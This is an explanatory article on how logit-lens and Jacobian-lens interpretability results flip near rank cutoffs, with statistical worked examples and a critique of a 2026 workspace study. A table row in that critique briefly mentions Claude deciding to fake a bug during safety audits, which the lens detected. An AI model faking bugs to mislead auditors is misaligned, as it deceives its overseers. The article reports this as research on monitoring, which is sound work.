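# Single-Prompt Interpretability Results Near a Rank Cutoff: Why They Flip and What a Few Runs Can Show

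## How a hidden state is read as a ranked list of words

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained model between its input and its output. For language models, one family of methods converts the numbers a model holds partway through its computation into a list of words, ranked from best match to worst. Suppose a model is answering the question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" If "spider" ranks high on the list, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word, researchers take this as a sign that the model has identified the animal.

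"High" is usually defined by a cutoff. For example, the word counts as present if it is among the top ten and as absent otherwise. Some published examples test each condition with a single prompt on a single model. When the word ranks close to the cutoff, a small change of wording, layer or model can cause a flip, which is a change in the result from "present" to "absent" or the reverse.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

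A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, often of more than a hundred thousand tokens, and at every step it scores each one as a candidate to come next.

At each token position, the model holds a vector, an ordered list of usually several thousand numbers. At first, the vector encodes little more than which token is there. The model then passes it through a stack of layers, a few dozen in many current models. Each layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the current vector instead of overwriting it. Researchers therefore picture the vector as a channel running through all the layers and call it the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is a hidden state, written $h$.

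After the last layer comes a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model rescales the final hidden state (a step written "norm") and takes its inner product with each row: it multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. That gives one score per token, the logit. A last function, softmax, turns the logits $s$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

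$$\text{softmax}(s)_w = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}$$

The model normally applies $W_U$ only once, after the last layer. The methods discussed here apply it to hidden states from earlier layers. They are readouts, meaning procedures that turn a hidden state into scores a person can interpret.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The simplest readout is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It takes a hidden state from some intermediate layer and sends it straight through the model's final step:

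$$\text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h))$$

As the Hugging Face community article *J-Space* (2026) explains, the result is roughly the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The method takes very little compute, but it assumes that a middle layer stores information in the same coordinates as the last one, which is less plausible for earlier layers. A hidden state from too early a layer can produce gibberish even if it holds something intelligible in another format.

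The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, puts a correction for this between the hidden state and $W_U$. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, introduced it. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Nudge one number in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and every number in the final hidden state, at that position and at later ones, shifts a little; the Jacobian records how much each shifts per unit of nudge. The J-lens uses an average of such tables,

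$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)},$$

where $L$ stands for the last layer and the average runs over starting positions $t$, over the same and all later positions $t'$, and over a collection of texts (one thousand sequences of 128 tokens in the standard version). The readout is then

$$\text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h)).$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which leaves $h$ as it is, gives back the logit lens.

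Why average at all? A Jacobian from one prompt mixes two things, in the account of Gurnee and colleagues: the model's general disposition to put a concept into words, and the particular job that the concept is doing in that prompt. Averaging over many unrelated texts is supposed to wash out the particular job. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what survives. For a nudge of unit length in direction $v$, the length of the averaged response splits into three factors:

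$$\|J v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ lie between 0 and 1. A direction can therefore have a large effect on every prompt and still be absent from the lens. For example, if a nudge raises the score of "yes" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the changes average to zero.

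The same paper points out that an average Jacobian may not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages. So a J-lens list describes what a hidden state would tend to make the model say across contexts, which may differ from what the remaining layers do with that state on a particular prompt. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, treats the lens as a useful approximation and tells readers to expect noise, missed concepts and false positives.

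### Ranks, cutoffs and margins

Sorting the scores gives each token a rank, with rank 1 at the top. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) shows that this ranking requires only one inner product per token, $\langle d(w), h \rangle$, where $d(w)$ is a fixed direction for token $w$ at that layer. Softmax keeps the order of the scores. The normalization in the paper's models divides all scores by the same positive number, which also keeps the order. It also applies fixed weights to the entries of the vector, but these can be folded into $d(w)$. The rank of $w$ is one plus the number of tokens with a larger inner product.

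A word's rank depends on the inner products of all the words in the vocabulary. "Spider" can fall from rank 8 to rank 12 while its own inner product stays the same, if the inner products of four lower-ranked words rise above it.

Here is the top of an invented list for the question about the animal that spins webs:

| Word | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| legs | 14.1 | 1 |
| spider | 13.8 | 2 |
| web | 13.2 | 3 |
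| eight | 12.9 | 4 |
| insect | 12.7 | 5 |

"Spider" is present with a cutoff at the top 3 and absent with a cutoff at the top 1, although the model hasn't changed. The margin, which is the target word's score minus the score it must beat to make the cutoff, measures how close the result was. For the top 3, "spider" must beat "eight", the third-best of the other words, so its margin is 13.8 − 12.9 = 0.9. For the top 1, it must beat "legs", and its margin is −0.3. A present-or-absent verdict doesn't show these margins, and neither does a rank, since the gap between two neighbours on the list may be large or tiny.

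No rule fixes the cutoff. Gurnee and colleagues require rank 1 in one experiment and accept the top 10 in another. In the rank-1 experiment, the target word can qualify at any layer and position searched, so the test is easier to pass than "rank 1" suggests. For example, a search over 25 layers and ten positions would produce 250 lists, and the word would need to rank first in only one of them. Any other word would have the same 250 chances. Researchers therefore compare the target with control words, which match it in some respect, such as frequency, and should not be present if the claim is right.

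Researchers are just as free to choose the target words. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures how strongly a model's hidden states point to falsity by counting certain words among the top ten J-lens tokens. The list has 15 English and 35 Chinese words, plus their single-token variants, and includes "confusing" and "misunderstanding" as well as "false" and "untrue". Someone who distinguished confusion from falsity would remove some of these words and get a lower count from the same hidden states.

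Both lenses score only single tokens, so no choice of cutoff lets them name the many concepts that have no single-token name. Gong and colleagues describe a prompt whose unstated intermediate idea is a black hole. The J-lens shows "black" at rank 8, but "black" would fit black coffee equally well. The Anthropic review suggests that some tokens may also have larger rows in $W_U$ than others. Their scores would then vary more, and they would reach the top of lists more often for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

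### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose "spider" is at rank 2. A researcher could describe this result in three ways, with very different meanings.

- The prompt claim: on this prompt, at this layer and position, this readout put "spider" at rank 2.
- The model claim: this model represents the unstated animal when it answers questions of this kind.
- The general claim: language models represent unstated intermediate steps when they answer such questions.

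The prompt claim is a report of a calculation that anyone with the same model, prompt and readout can check. The model claim is about a condition, which is something a researcher varies on purpose. Here the condition is "questions that require an unstated intermediate step", as opposed to questions that don't. An item is a single prompt with its target word, and very many items would fit the condition. The general claim also covers other models, including some that nobody has trained yet.

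Getting from the prompt claim to the model claim takes two inferences. The first is that a word on the list reflects a concept the model uses. *J-Space* points out that a list containing "spider" looks convincing because the reader already knows the intended answer. To show that the model uses the concept, researchers have to intervene, for instance by swapping the spider direction for the ant direction and checking whether the answer changes from eight to six. The second inference is that what holds for one item holds for all similar items, and an intervention on the same single prompt provides no evidence for this.

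This is where the exactness of the computation can give false comfort. Suppose that the forward pass (one run of the model over the prompt) returns the same numbers every time, to the last digit. There is then no measurement noise in the ordinary sense, and it may seem odd to speak of uncertainty at all. But consider what the verdict depends on. Write it as a function

$$V(\text{item}, \text{wording}, \text{position}, \text{layer}, \text{model}, \text{readout})$$

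that equals 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". For fixed arguments, $V$ is a fixed number, and the prompt claim is about that number. The model claim is about how often $V$ equals 1 as the item and the wording range over everything the condition covers. The general claim lets the model vary as well. A single run supplies one value of $V$, and a thousand repetitions supply the same value a thousand times. (Measuring one Norwegian to the nearest micrometre, over and over, will not yield the average height of Norwegians.) A single "present" is what one would nearly always see if the word makes the cutoff on 95% of such prompts. One would also see it three times in ten if the word makes the cutoff on only 30% of them.

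All this assumes that the prompt was chosen at random from the possible prompts, which is often not true of illustrative prompts. If an author tries twenty prompts and prints the most striking result, the claim about that prompt is still true, but it supports the claim about the model much less than a result from even one random prompt would.

### What can vary

Eight things can change between one run and another that tests the same idea.

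- The item. A question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, with "Mars" as the target, tests the same condition as the question about the spider.
- The paraphrase. "The animal that spins webs" can become "the creature that weaves webs", with target and answer unchanged.
- The position. One researcher reads the hidden state at "webs", another at the last token of the prompt.
- The layer. When *J-Space* applied the J-lens to the small open model Gemma 3 4B, "spiders" was the leading concept at layers 22 to 24, and at layer 25 the list shifted towards "legs" and "claws". *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, guards against picking a flattering layer by fixing it in advance at two-thirds of the model's depth.
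- The model. The logit lens gives plausible predictions on some models and fails to on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023).
- The seed for model training. A seed is the random start of a process. A developer who trained the same design twice on the same data, from two random starts, would end up with two different sets of weights, and "spider" might rank 8th in one and 12th in the other.
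- The seed for sampling outputs. Models usually pick each next token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can lead to many different continuations, or rollouts. *U-Space* uses three generation seeds. This source matters only when the readout covers text that the model itself has written; hidden states at the prompt's own tokens are complete before any sampling begins. A hundred rollouts of one prompt are still one item.
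- The seed for fitting the readout. The J-lens needs a collection of texts for its average, and a different random selection of texts gives a slightly different $J_\ell$.

Researchers tend to treat a published lens as part of the equipment, so it is easy to forget that it was fitted to a set of texts. The number of texts varies widely. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* fits its lens on 24, *U-Space* fits one of its lenses on 100, and Gurnee and colleagues use a thousand. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, held the hidden states fixed and changed only the texts. On the model Ministral-3-8B, two lenses fitted on separate sets of 100 texts in the same language put different tokens at rank 1 for 1% to 10% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer and the language. That is a fair estimate of how often a new random selection of 100 texts would change the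 top-1 result for that model.

The language of the texts, which the researcher chooses, had a far larger effect than the seed. Lenses fitted on English and on Chinese ranked different tokens first on 64% to 100% of the prompts. For example, when Qwen3.5-9B processed a Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, the English-fitted lens ranked "London" first, and the Chinese-fitted lens ranked the Chinese word for London first. A researcher with "London" as the target and a top-1 cutoff would have recorded "present" with the English-fitted lens and "absent" with the Chinese-fitted one, from the same hidden state.

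## One prompt, two conditions and a cutoff at rank ten: a worked example

This example and all its numbers are invented. A researcher suspects that a model is more likely to work out the unstated animal in the spider question if the prompt tells it to take its time. In condition A, she puts "Think carefully" before the question, and in condition B, "Answer at once". She writes one prompt for each condition, applies the J-lens at one layer and one position, and counts "spider" as present if it ranks in the top 10.

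| Condition | Score of "spider" | Tenth-highest score among the other words | Margin | Rank | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Think carefully" | 11.75 | 11.60 | +0.15 | 8 | present |
| B: "Answer at once" | 11.45 | 11.65 | −0.20 | 14 | absent |

"Present in A, absent in B" looks like an effect of the instruction. To judge whether it is, she needs to know how often she would get the same result if the instruction had no effect.

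### From margins to pass rates

For a cutoff at rank $K$, the margin is

$$m = s_{\text{target}} - s_{(K)},$$

where $s_{(K)}$ is the $K$-th highest score among the other words. The target passes when $m > 0$. The bar moves from prompt to prompt, since it is the score of whichever word happens to be in that place. Between A and B, "spider" lost 0.30 points and the bar rose by 0.05, so the margin fell by 0.35.

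Now let the researcher write many more items for one condition, about planets, capitals and so on. Each has its own margin. Suppose that these margins follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then the chance that a randomly chosen item passes is

$$P(m > 0) = \Phi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines pass-or-fail abilities in the same form, as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold.

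| $\mu/\sigma$ | Chance that one item passes | Chance that two items disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 49% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 4% |

The last column is $2p(1-p)$, the chance that two items drawn independently from the same condition give different verdicts, where $p$ is the chance that an item passes. When the mean margin is zero, an item is as likely to pass as to fail, and a mean margin of a fifth of a standard deviation barely changes that. At $\mu/\sigma = 1$ the word passes on five items out of six, which most people would call a solid effect, but two researchers who each tested one item would still contradict each other about a quarter of the time.

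### How crowded the ranks are

A small drop in score can move a word from rank 8 to rank 14, though the researcher might consider that fall substantial. Suppose that the vocabulary has 150,000 words and that their scores on a single list follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_V$. (This differs from $\sigma$, which is the spread of the target's margin among items.) About $r$ of the 150,000 words then score at least as high as the word at rank $r$, so we can estimate how far that word's score is above the average.

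| Rank | Height above the average word |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.35 $\sigma_V$ |
| 5 | 3.99 $\sigma_V$ |
| 10 | 3.82 $\sigma_V$ |
| 20 | 3.65 $\sigma_V$ |
| 100 | 3.21 $\sigma_V$ |
| 1,000 | 2.47 $\sigma_V$ |

A drop of 0.17 standard deviations in a word's score moves it from rank 10 to rank 20. The same drop moves a word from rank 5 to rank 10. This is because the top of a normal distribution thins out roughly exponentially, so equal steps in score multiply the rank by roughly equal factors. In the middle of the list, the same drop moves a word about ten thousand places.

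The scores in the constructed case average 4 with a $\sigma_V$ of 2, so the researcher's entire effect, 0.17 $\sigma_V$, is about 0.35 points.

Real lists follow this pattern only in part. *Top-nσ* (2024), a study of how language models pick their next token, found that the scores of the vast majority of tokens follow a normal distribution, while a small group of plausible next tokens stands apart from it. Those scores came from a model's final output, and scores from a lens applied to a middle layer may be distributed differently. If they are distributed the same way, rank 10 could fall in the leading group, where the gaps between scores can be wide, or at the edge of the majority, where many scores are close together.

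### A difference between two conditions that do not differ

Suppose the instruction does nothing and both conditions have a mean margin of zero. Each item then passes half the time. If the two margins are independent, the chance of "present in A, absent in B" is ½ × ½, or 25%. The reverse result has the same chance, so half of all such experiments would show a difference between the conditions. The researcher could probably have explained the reverse result too, perhaps by saying that haste forces the model to commit to an animal.

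She did use the same question in both conditions, which helps. A question that makes "spider" prominent under one instruction probably does so under the other, so the margins correlate. For a correlation $\rho$ between two normally distributed margins with mean zero,

$$P(\text{A passes, B fails}) = \frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}.$$

At $\rho = 0.5$ the arcsine is $\pi/6$, and the result is 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6, or about 17%. At $\rho = 0.9$ it is still 7%.

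The result gives a sceptic only limited reason to believe that the instruction has an effect. The observed pair would be certain if the instruction were so powerful that A always passed and B always failed, and would have a probability of 1/4 if the instruction had no effect and the margins were independent. The result therefore favours the strongest possible effect over no effect by a factor of only 4 (or 6, with a correlation of 0.5). For a modest effect that raises the mean margin to 0.2$\sigma$ in A and lowers it to −0.2$\sigma$ in B, the observed pair has a probability of 0.58 × 0.58, or 34%, and the factor is about 1.3.

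Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern gave the classic account of this mistake in 2006, and Gelman's blog post *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* makes the same argument briefly. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. *Banishing "Black/White Thinking"*, a paper on teaching statistics, turns these into two drugs that help sick mice stay on a rotating rod for 25 and 10 seconds longer. Drug A passes the usual significance test (p = 0.012) and drug B doesn't (p = 0.32). Each test compares one drug with no effect, so the two results don't show that A works better than B. The difference between the drugs is 15 seconds, with a standard error of $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} = 14.1$, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

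The problem with a cutoff extends well beyond borderline cases, such as rank 10 passing and rank 11 failing. Gelman makes this argument for p-values in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). Most researchers ignore a result with p = 0.2 and regard p = 0.005 as very strong evidence, but two identical experiments could easily produce both, because the estimates differ by only 1.1 standard errors.

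Suppose that "spider" had ranked 5th in A and 40th in B. On the idealised list, these positions are about 1.05 points apart. If $\sigma$ is 1.5 points in each condition, the difference between two independent margins has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. The gap between 5th and 40th is therefore only about half a standard deviation, even though it looks decisive.

Researchers in other fields often make this mistake. In brain imaging, the mistake is to find activity in one comparison and none in another, and conclude that the two differ. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* uses an existing nickname for this, the "imager's fallacy", and asks for a direct statistical comparison of the effects. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies of whether a treatment affects males and females differently. Researchers tested for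 that difference only 29% of the time, and otherwise most often noted that one sex had a significant result and the other didn't. The paper also cites an earlier count of 520 neuroscience articles, which found the error in about half of those whose design allowed it.

In the spider case, the researcher already has both margins, so she can compare them directly by subtracting one from the other, which gives 0.35. If each margin has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two have correlation $\rho$, their difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2 - 2\rho}$, which is 1.5 points when $\sigma = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$. Her effect is less than a quarter of that standard deviation.

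### What a yes or no throws away

Suppose she accepts this and writes a hundred items. If she records only whether each one passes, she still loses information.

*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) examined psychologists' habit of splitting people into "high" and "low" groups on a continuous measure. After such a split, two people just on either side of the line count as different, while the person just above it counts as equal to the highest scorer. A top-10 cutoff likewise treats ranks 10 and 11 as different and ranks 1 and 10 as the same.

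For a normally distributed variable, splitting it multiplies its correlation with anything else by

$$\frac{h}{\sqrt{pq}},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the shares above and below the split and $h$ is the height of the normal curve there. At the median, $h = 0.399$ and $p = q = 0.5$, so the factor is 0.798. Its square, 0.637 or exactly $2/\pi$, is the efficiency: roughly the share of the sample that would have given the same statistical power without the split. In an example by MacCallum and colleagues, a median split cost as much power as throwing away 18 of 50 participants.

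They were splitting a predictor and the researcher is splitting an outcome, but the factor is the same because correlation is symmetric. For detecting a small difference between conditions, a hundred pass/fail results are about as informative as 64 margins in the best case, when the cutoff is at the median. By the formula, that falls to 44 margins at $\mu/\sigma = 1$ and 13 at $\mu/\sigma = 2$. When 98% of items pass, nearly all the verdicts are identical, and a condition that moved every margin a little would leave most of them unchanged.

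A split can also make a result look stronger by chance. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 50 observations with a true correlation of 0.30, and the median split raised the observed correlation in 2,430 of them. So if a researcher tries the analysis with and without a cutoff and finds a stronger effect with it, she has learned very little about whether the cutoff was a good idea.

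### The same argument about benchmarks

A better-known version of this argument concerns benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to test AI systems. In 2022, researchers described "emergent abilities", which small models lacked and larger models seemed to acquire all at once. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these apparent jumps often came from the scoring.

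Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and earns credit only if all five digits are right. If each digit is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of credit is $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong digits falls in equal steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digits aren't really independent. When they rescored the same arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

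They also blamed small test sets. A test of $n$ questions cannot give a score between 0 and $1/n$, so a model with a true accuracy of 1% will more often than not score zero on 50 questions and seem to lack the ability. When tested on more questions, the small models scored above chance. In the extreme case, a test with one question can only give a score of 0% or 100%.

The argument is still disputed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks in two ways, by the probability the model assigned to the right answer and by the squared error of its probabilities. Performance still rose sharply from about the same point in training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes that the claimed abilities "evaporate" in Schaeffer and colleagues' own figures.

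In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a different reason for real jumps. They trained small models on addition from hundreds of training seeds and tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of successes and one of failures, and the clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. They then took 80 copies of a small Qwen model, randomly reset the last layer of each and trained them further on the same mixture of texts. Some copies learned the multiple-choice format, while others stayed near zero. Two clusters again appeared in the continuous loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others.

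I think the critics' evidence matters for lens results too, because it marks where the normal model of margins would fail.

Suppose that half of a condition's items have margins near +5 and the other half near −5. The mean is zero and the pass rate is 50%, as in the first row of the pass-rate table, but a rewording that shifts margins by a few tenths of a point would not flip any of these results. The cutoff then marks a real division between items that evoke the word and items that don't. A plot of the margins would distinguish this case from one where all the margins cluster around zero, but a list of passes and failures would not.

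### What cutoffs are good for

MacCallum and colleagues accept that a split could be defended if the discarded information is mostly error, or if discarding it brings a benefit that outweighs the loss. Both defences are plausible for ranked word lists.

The benefit of a cutoff is that people can read the result. A J-lens list has as many entries as the vocabulary, for every layer and position, and nobody can inspect them all, but ten words fit on a line. Some decisions also require a cutoff, as Gelman concedes with the example of the voting age. A person who is 18 differs little from someone a day short of 18, but it doesn't follow that there should be no age limit.

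The far tail of a ranked list carries little information. On the idealised list, a fall from rank 40,000 to rank 60,000 is a drop of 0.37 $\sigma_V$, among words that have nothing to do with the prompt. If the researcher averaged raw ranks over her items, a few such falls would outweigh everything that happened in the top hundred. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a related problem in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into fixed categories. When the task was to recognise inputs unlike anything in the training data, the scores of irrelevant categories mostly added noise. The paper's method therefore kept only the top $N$ scores, and its success depended largely on the choice of $N$.

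*Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) accepts splitting a variable when it is highly skewed, as raw ranks certainly are. MacCallum and colleagues would rather transform such a variable than split it. The logarithm of the rank is an obvious candidate because, near the top, it changes almost in proportion to the score. Using the margin instead avoids the problem altogether.

Cutoffs also do much less harm when there are many items, or when the ranks are far from the cutoff. Gong and colleagues extended the J-lens to phrases and counted how often their method put the target in the top 10 in at least one layer within a band chosen in advance. They used 2,400 prompts per model, so one flip changes a model's pass rate by 0.04 percentage points. They also compared a phrase used sarcastically with the same phrase used sincerely. The concept "humour or irony" ranked 3rd in the sarcastic context and 4,930th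 in the sincere one. Cutoffs of 10, 100 and 1,000 all give the same verdicts there, though the result still comes from only one pair of contexts.

### When one item is enough

A single item can support a claim about a condition if its margin is several times $\sigma$. But $\sigma$ has to come from other items, because one margin has no spread. Rewordings of the spider question aren't enough, because they don't show how much the margin varies between questions about different topics, such as spiders, planets and capitals.

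Suppose the researcher knows $\sigma$, has one margin $m$, and had no prior idea of $\mu$. Her item may lie about $\sigma$ above or below the condition's mean, and the next item will have its own deviation. Her prediction for the next margin is therefore centred on $m$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, and the chance that the next item passes is $\Phi(m/(\sigma\sqrt{2}))$. This chance is 76% for a margin of 1$\sigma$, 92% for 2$\sigma$, 98% for 3$\sigma$ and 99.8% for 4$\sigma$. Her margin in condition A was 0.15 points, or 0.1$\sigma$, which gives 53%.

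These figures apply if the item was drawn at random and she knows $\sigma$ well. If she had instead tried twenty items in a condition with a mean margin of zero and kept the best, its margin would average 1.87$\sigma$. It would exceed 2$\sigma$ in 37% of such searches and 4$\sigma$ in fewer than one in a thousand. A handful of items also gives only a rough estimate of $\sigma$.

A high rank alone doesn't guarantee a margin of this size. With $\sigma$ at 1.5 points and the bar at 11.6, a 3$\sigma$ margin requires a score of 16.1. The top word on the idealised list scores only about 12.7, so "spider" could rank first and still lack that margin. It would have to score several points above the other words, which is possible on real lists but can't be seen from the rank. A safe "absent" is just as hard to get. At rank 40, "spider" would have missed the top 10 by only 0.7 points. To miss it by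 3$\sigma$, it would have to fall to about rank 9,000.

The claim that the two instructions differ rests on the difference between the margins, which has its own standard deviation of 1.5 points. To support the claim, "spider" would have to do at least 4.5 points (three standard deviations) better after "Think carefully" than after "Answer at once". The researcher found a difference of 0.35 points.

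## Anthropic's 2026 workspace study: single examples and pooled trials

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study that introduced the J-lens, includes both single examples and tests pooled over many prompts. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that people are conscious of whatever enters a small shared "workspace" that many parts of the brain can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something with a similar function, which they call the J-space, and that the J-lens gives an approximate view of its contents. They mostly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

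They usually introduce a claim with one worked example. Most of the claims also have a pooled test behind them, but some don't.

| Claim | Worked example | Pooled test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's reports of what it is thinking of depend on the J-space | replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" | replacements in 14 categories |
| Claude can hold a concept in mind on request | citrus fruits | three kinds of task, several phrasings and models |
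| Claude reasons through unstated steps | replacing "spider" with "ant" | 50 two-step questions, three models |
| One representation serves many uses | replacing "France" with "China" | 192 replacements over 16 kinds of question |
| The question asked affects whether a property's name enters the J-space | "adjective" at three positions or none | none, but five more examples |
| The lens shows unspoken intentions during safety audits | "panic" as Claude decides to fake a bug | none for the audit transcripts |

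### One passage, two questions

In the "adjective" example, Claude reads a short passage that breaks off just before an adjective. A question before the passage asks for either the next word or its part of speech. The researchers apply the J-lens at every token of the passage and count the positions where the label "adjective" is in the top 10 of the word list. The passage is the same in both conditions, so any difference between the lists must come from the question.

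After the next-word question, Claude answered "unacceptable", which is an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" was in the top 10 at any position. After the part-of-speech question, adjective-related words were in the top 10 at three positions. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude used the property both times, and that the question determined whether the property's name entered the J-space.

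They describe two such passages in the main text, this one and one about the past tense. An appendix adds four more, on British or American spelling, register, grammatical number and tone. Each of the six has one pair of questions. The text gives no pooled rate or ranks for them. The figures use darker shading for better ranks, but only within the top 10, so a position is unshaded whether the label is at rank 11 or rank 11,000.

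Without the missing ranks, we can't tell how much the contrast depends on the cutoff. If "adjective" was around rank 12 after the next-word question, a slightly looser cutoff would have erased the contrast, but if it was around rank 12,000, no reasonable cutoff would have. Finding the word at three positions instead of one adds little evidence, because neighbouring positions aren't independent. The same paper shows that in the middle layers, the top-ranked word tends to stay the same from one token to the next.

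All six passages favoured the naming question. If the question had no effect and each passage were equally likely to favour either condition, the chance of this would be 1/64, or 1.6%. That would be respectable evidence if the passages were a random sample, but the researchers present the later ones as additional examples "which display similar behavior" and don't report how many they tried, so the 1.6% may not apply.

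The example also lacks control words. The naming question contains the phrase "part of speech", which could raise the scores of "adjective", "noun" and "verb" alike. If "noun" was also in the top 10 at those three positions, the list may reflect only the topic of the question. Gurnee and colleagues don't discuss where "noun" ranked.

The absence of "adjective" after the next-word question also does not show what kind of structure the lens is detecting. Ostrow and colleagues attribute what the lens detects to the consistency of a direction's effects, but they take no position on whether such directions form a workspace.

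Other experiments in the study test the same idea on more items, and show that what Claude is asked matters for some properties and not for others. In one, Claude read eleven passages with lines of roughly fixed width. When asked only to continue the text, it broke the lines at about the right place, yet number words were essentially absent from the top 3. Number words appeared when Claude was asked for the length of a line, and most often when it was asked for the first letter of that number. This supports the claim that a question can bring a property into the J-space. In another experiment, with eight passages in various languages, the name of the language appeared about equally often whether Claude had to identify the language or merely continue the passage.

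A third experiment used 24 stimuli in each of four categories and measured scores directly, without a cutoff. Telling Claude to imagine a property, such as that some JavaScript code was written in Python, typically raised the score of the property's name by several standard deviations. A separate measure of whether the code really was Python, with its J-space part removed, hardly changed. This is much stronger evidence than results from six passages, but the instruction contains the word "Python", whereas the naming question in the original example doesn't contain "adjective".

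A single example can take on a more general meaning when others cite it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) present the adjective case as an ability of Claude's to bring a property into the J-space when a task demands it, even if that property would otherwise stay outside. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, so their reading deserves some weight. In the same paragraph they also cite the line-length result, which is based on eleven passages.

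### Thinking about citrus fruits

To test whether Claude can hold a concept in mind on request, the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first at a range of layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the J-lens lists moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" at successive layers.

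The pooled version covered three kinds of task: thinking of something in a category, evaluating an expression, and silently counting the characters in a line. It compared "think about X", "ignore X" and no instruction. For categories and expressions, a trial was a hit if the target ranked first at any layer and any position. For line lengths, the researchers calculated the share of first-ranked numbers that matched the true length.

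With no instruction, the target appeared on almost no trials. With "think about X", it appeared on a substantial fraction of trials, and more often in larger models. With "ignore X", it appeared less often than with "think about X" but more often than with no instruction. Gurnee and colleagues plot these rates but don't give the individual values or the number of trials in the text.

An appendix on phrasing changes how this result should be read. It adds a condition that mentions X without giving an instruction and another that forbids thinking about X. Each condition has five to eight phrasings. For categories and expressions, mentioning X produced a hit on most trials, and telling Claude to focus on X raised the rate only modestly. The rate when the thought was forbidden was about the same as when X was only mentioned. Calling X irrelevant to the task, however, brought the rate well below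 the mention rate on every model.

So most of the gap between "think about X" and no instruction comes from naming X in the prompt. Comparing a prompt that mentions X with one that calls it irrelevant is a better test of control, because both name X. The pooled trials give good evidence that an instruction can suppress a concept, but weaker evidence that an instruction can strengthen one.

For line lengths, the result also depended on the wording: on Opus 4.5, the share of correct numbers ranged from 14% to 56% across phrasings that all asked for the same thing. Some told Claude directly to count the characters, while others made less obvious requests, such as working out the column number. Two researchers who each picked one phrasing could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of four, even if each ran thousands of trials.

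### Hits at any layer and any position

To see how often luck alone would produce a hit under this rule, call one layer at one position a cell, and suppose that a search covers 25 layers and 20 positions, or 500 cells. If an unrelated word has a probability of 0.001 of ranking first in any one cell, and the cells are independent, the chance of at least one hit is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

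A useless instruction would then appear to work on about two trials in five.

The cells aren't independent, though. Adjacent layers and positions tend to have similar lists, so lucky hits come in clusters. If the lists were identical within each block of ten cells, the search would have only 50 independent chances, and the figure would fall to 4.9%. If all 500 lists were identical, it would be 0.1%.

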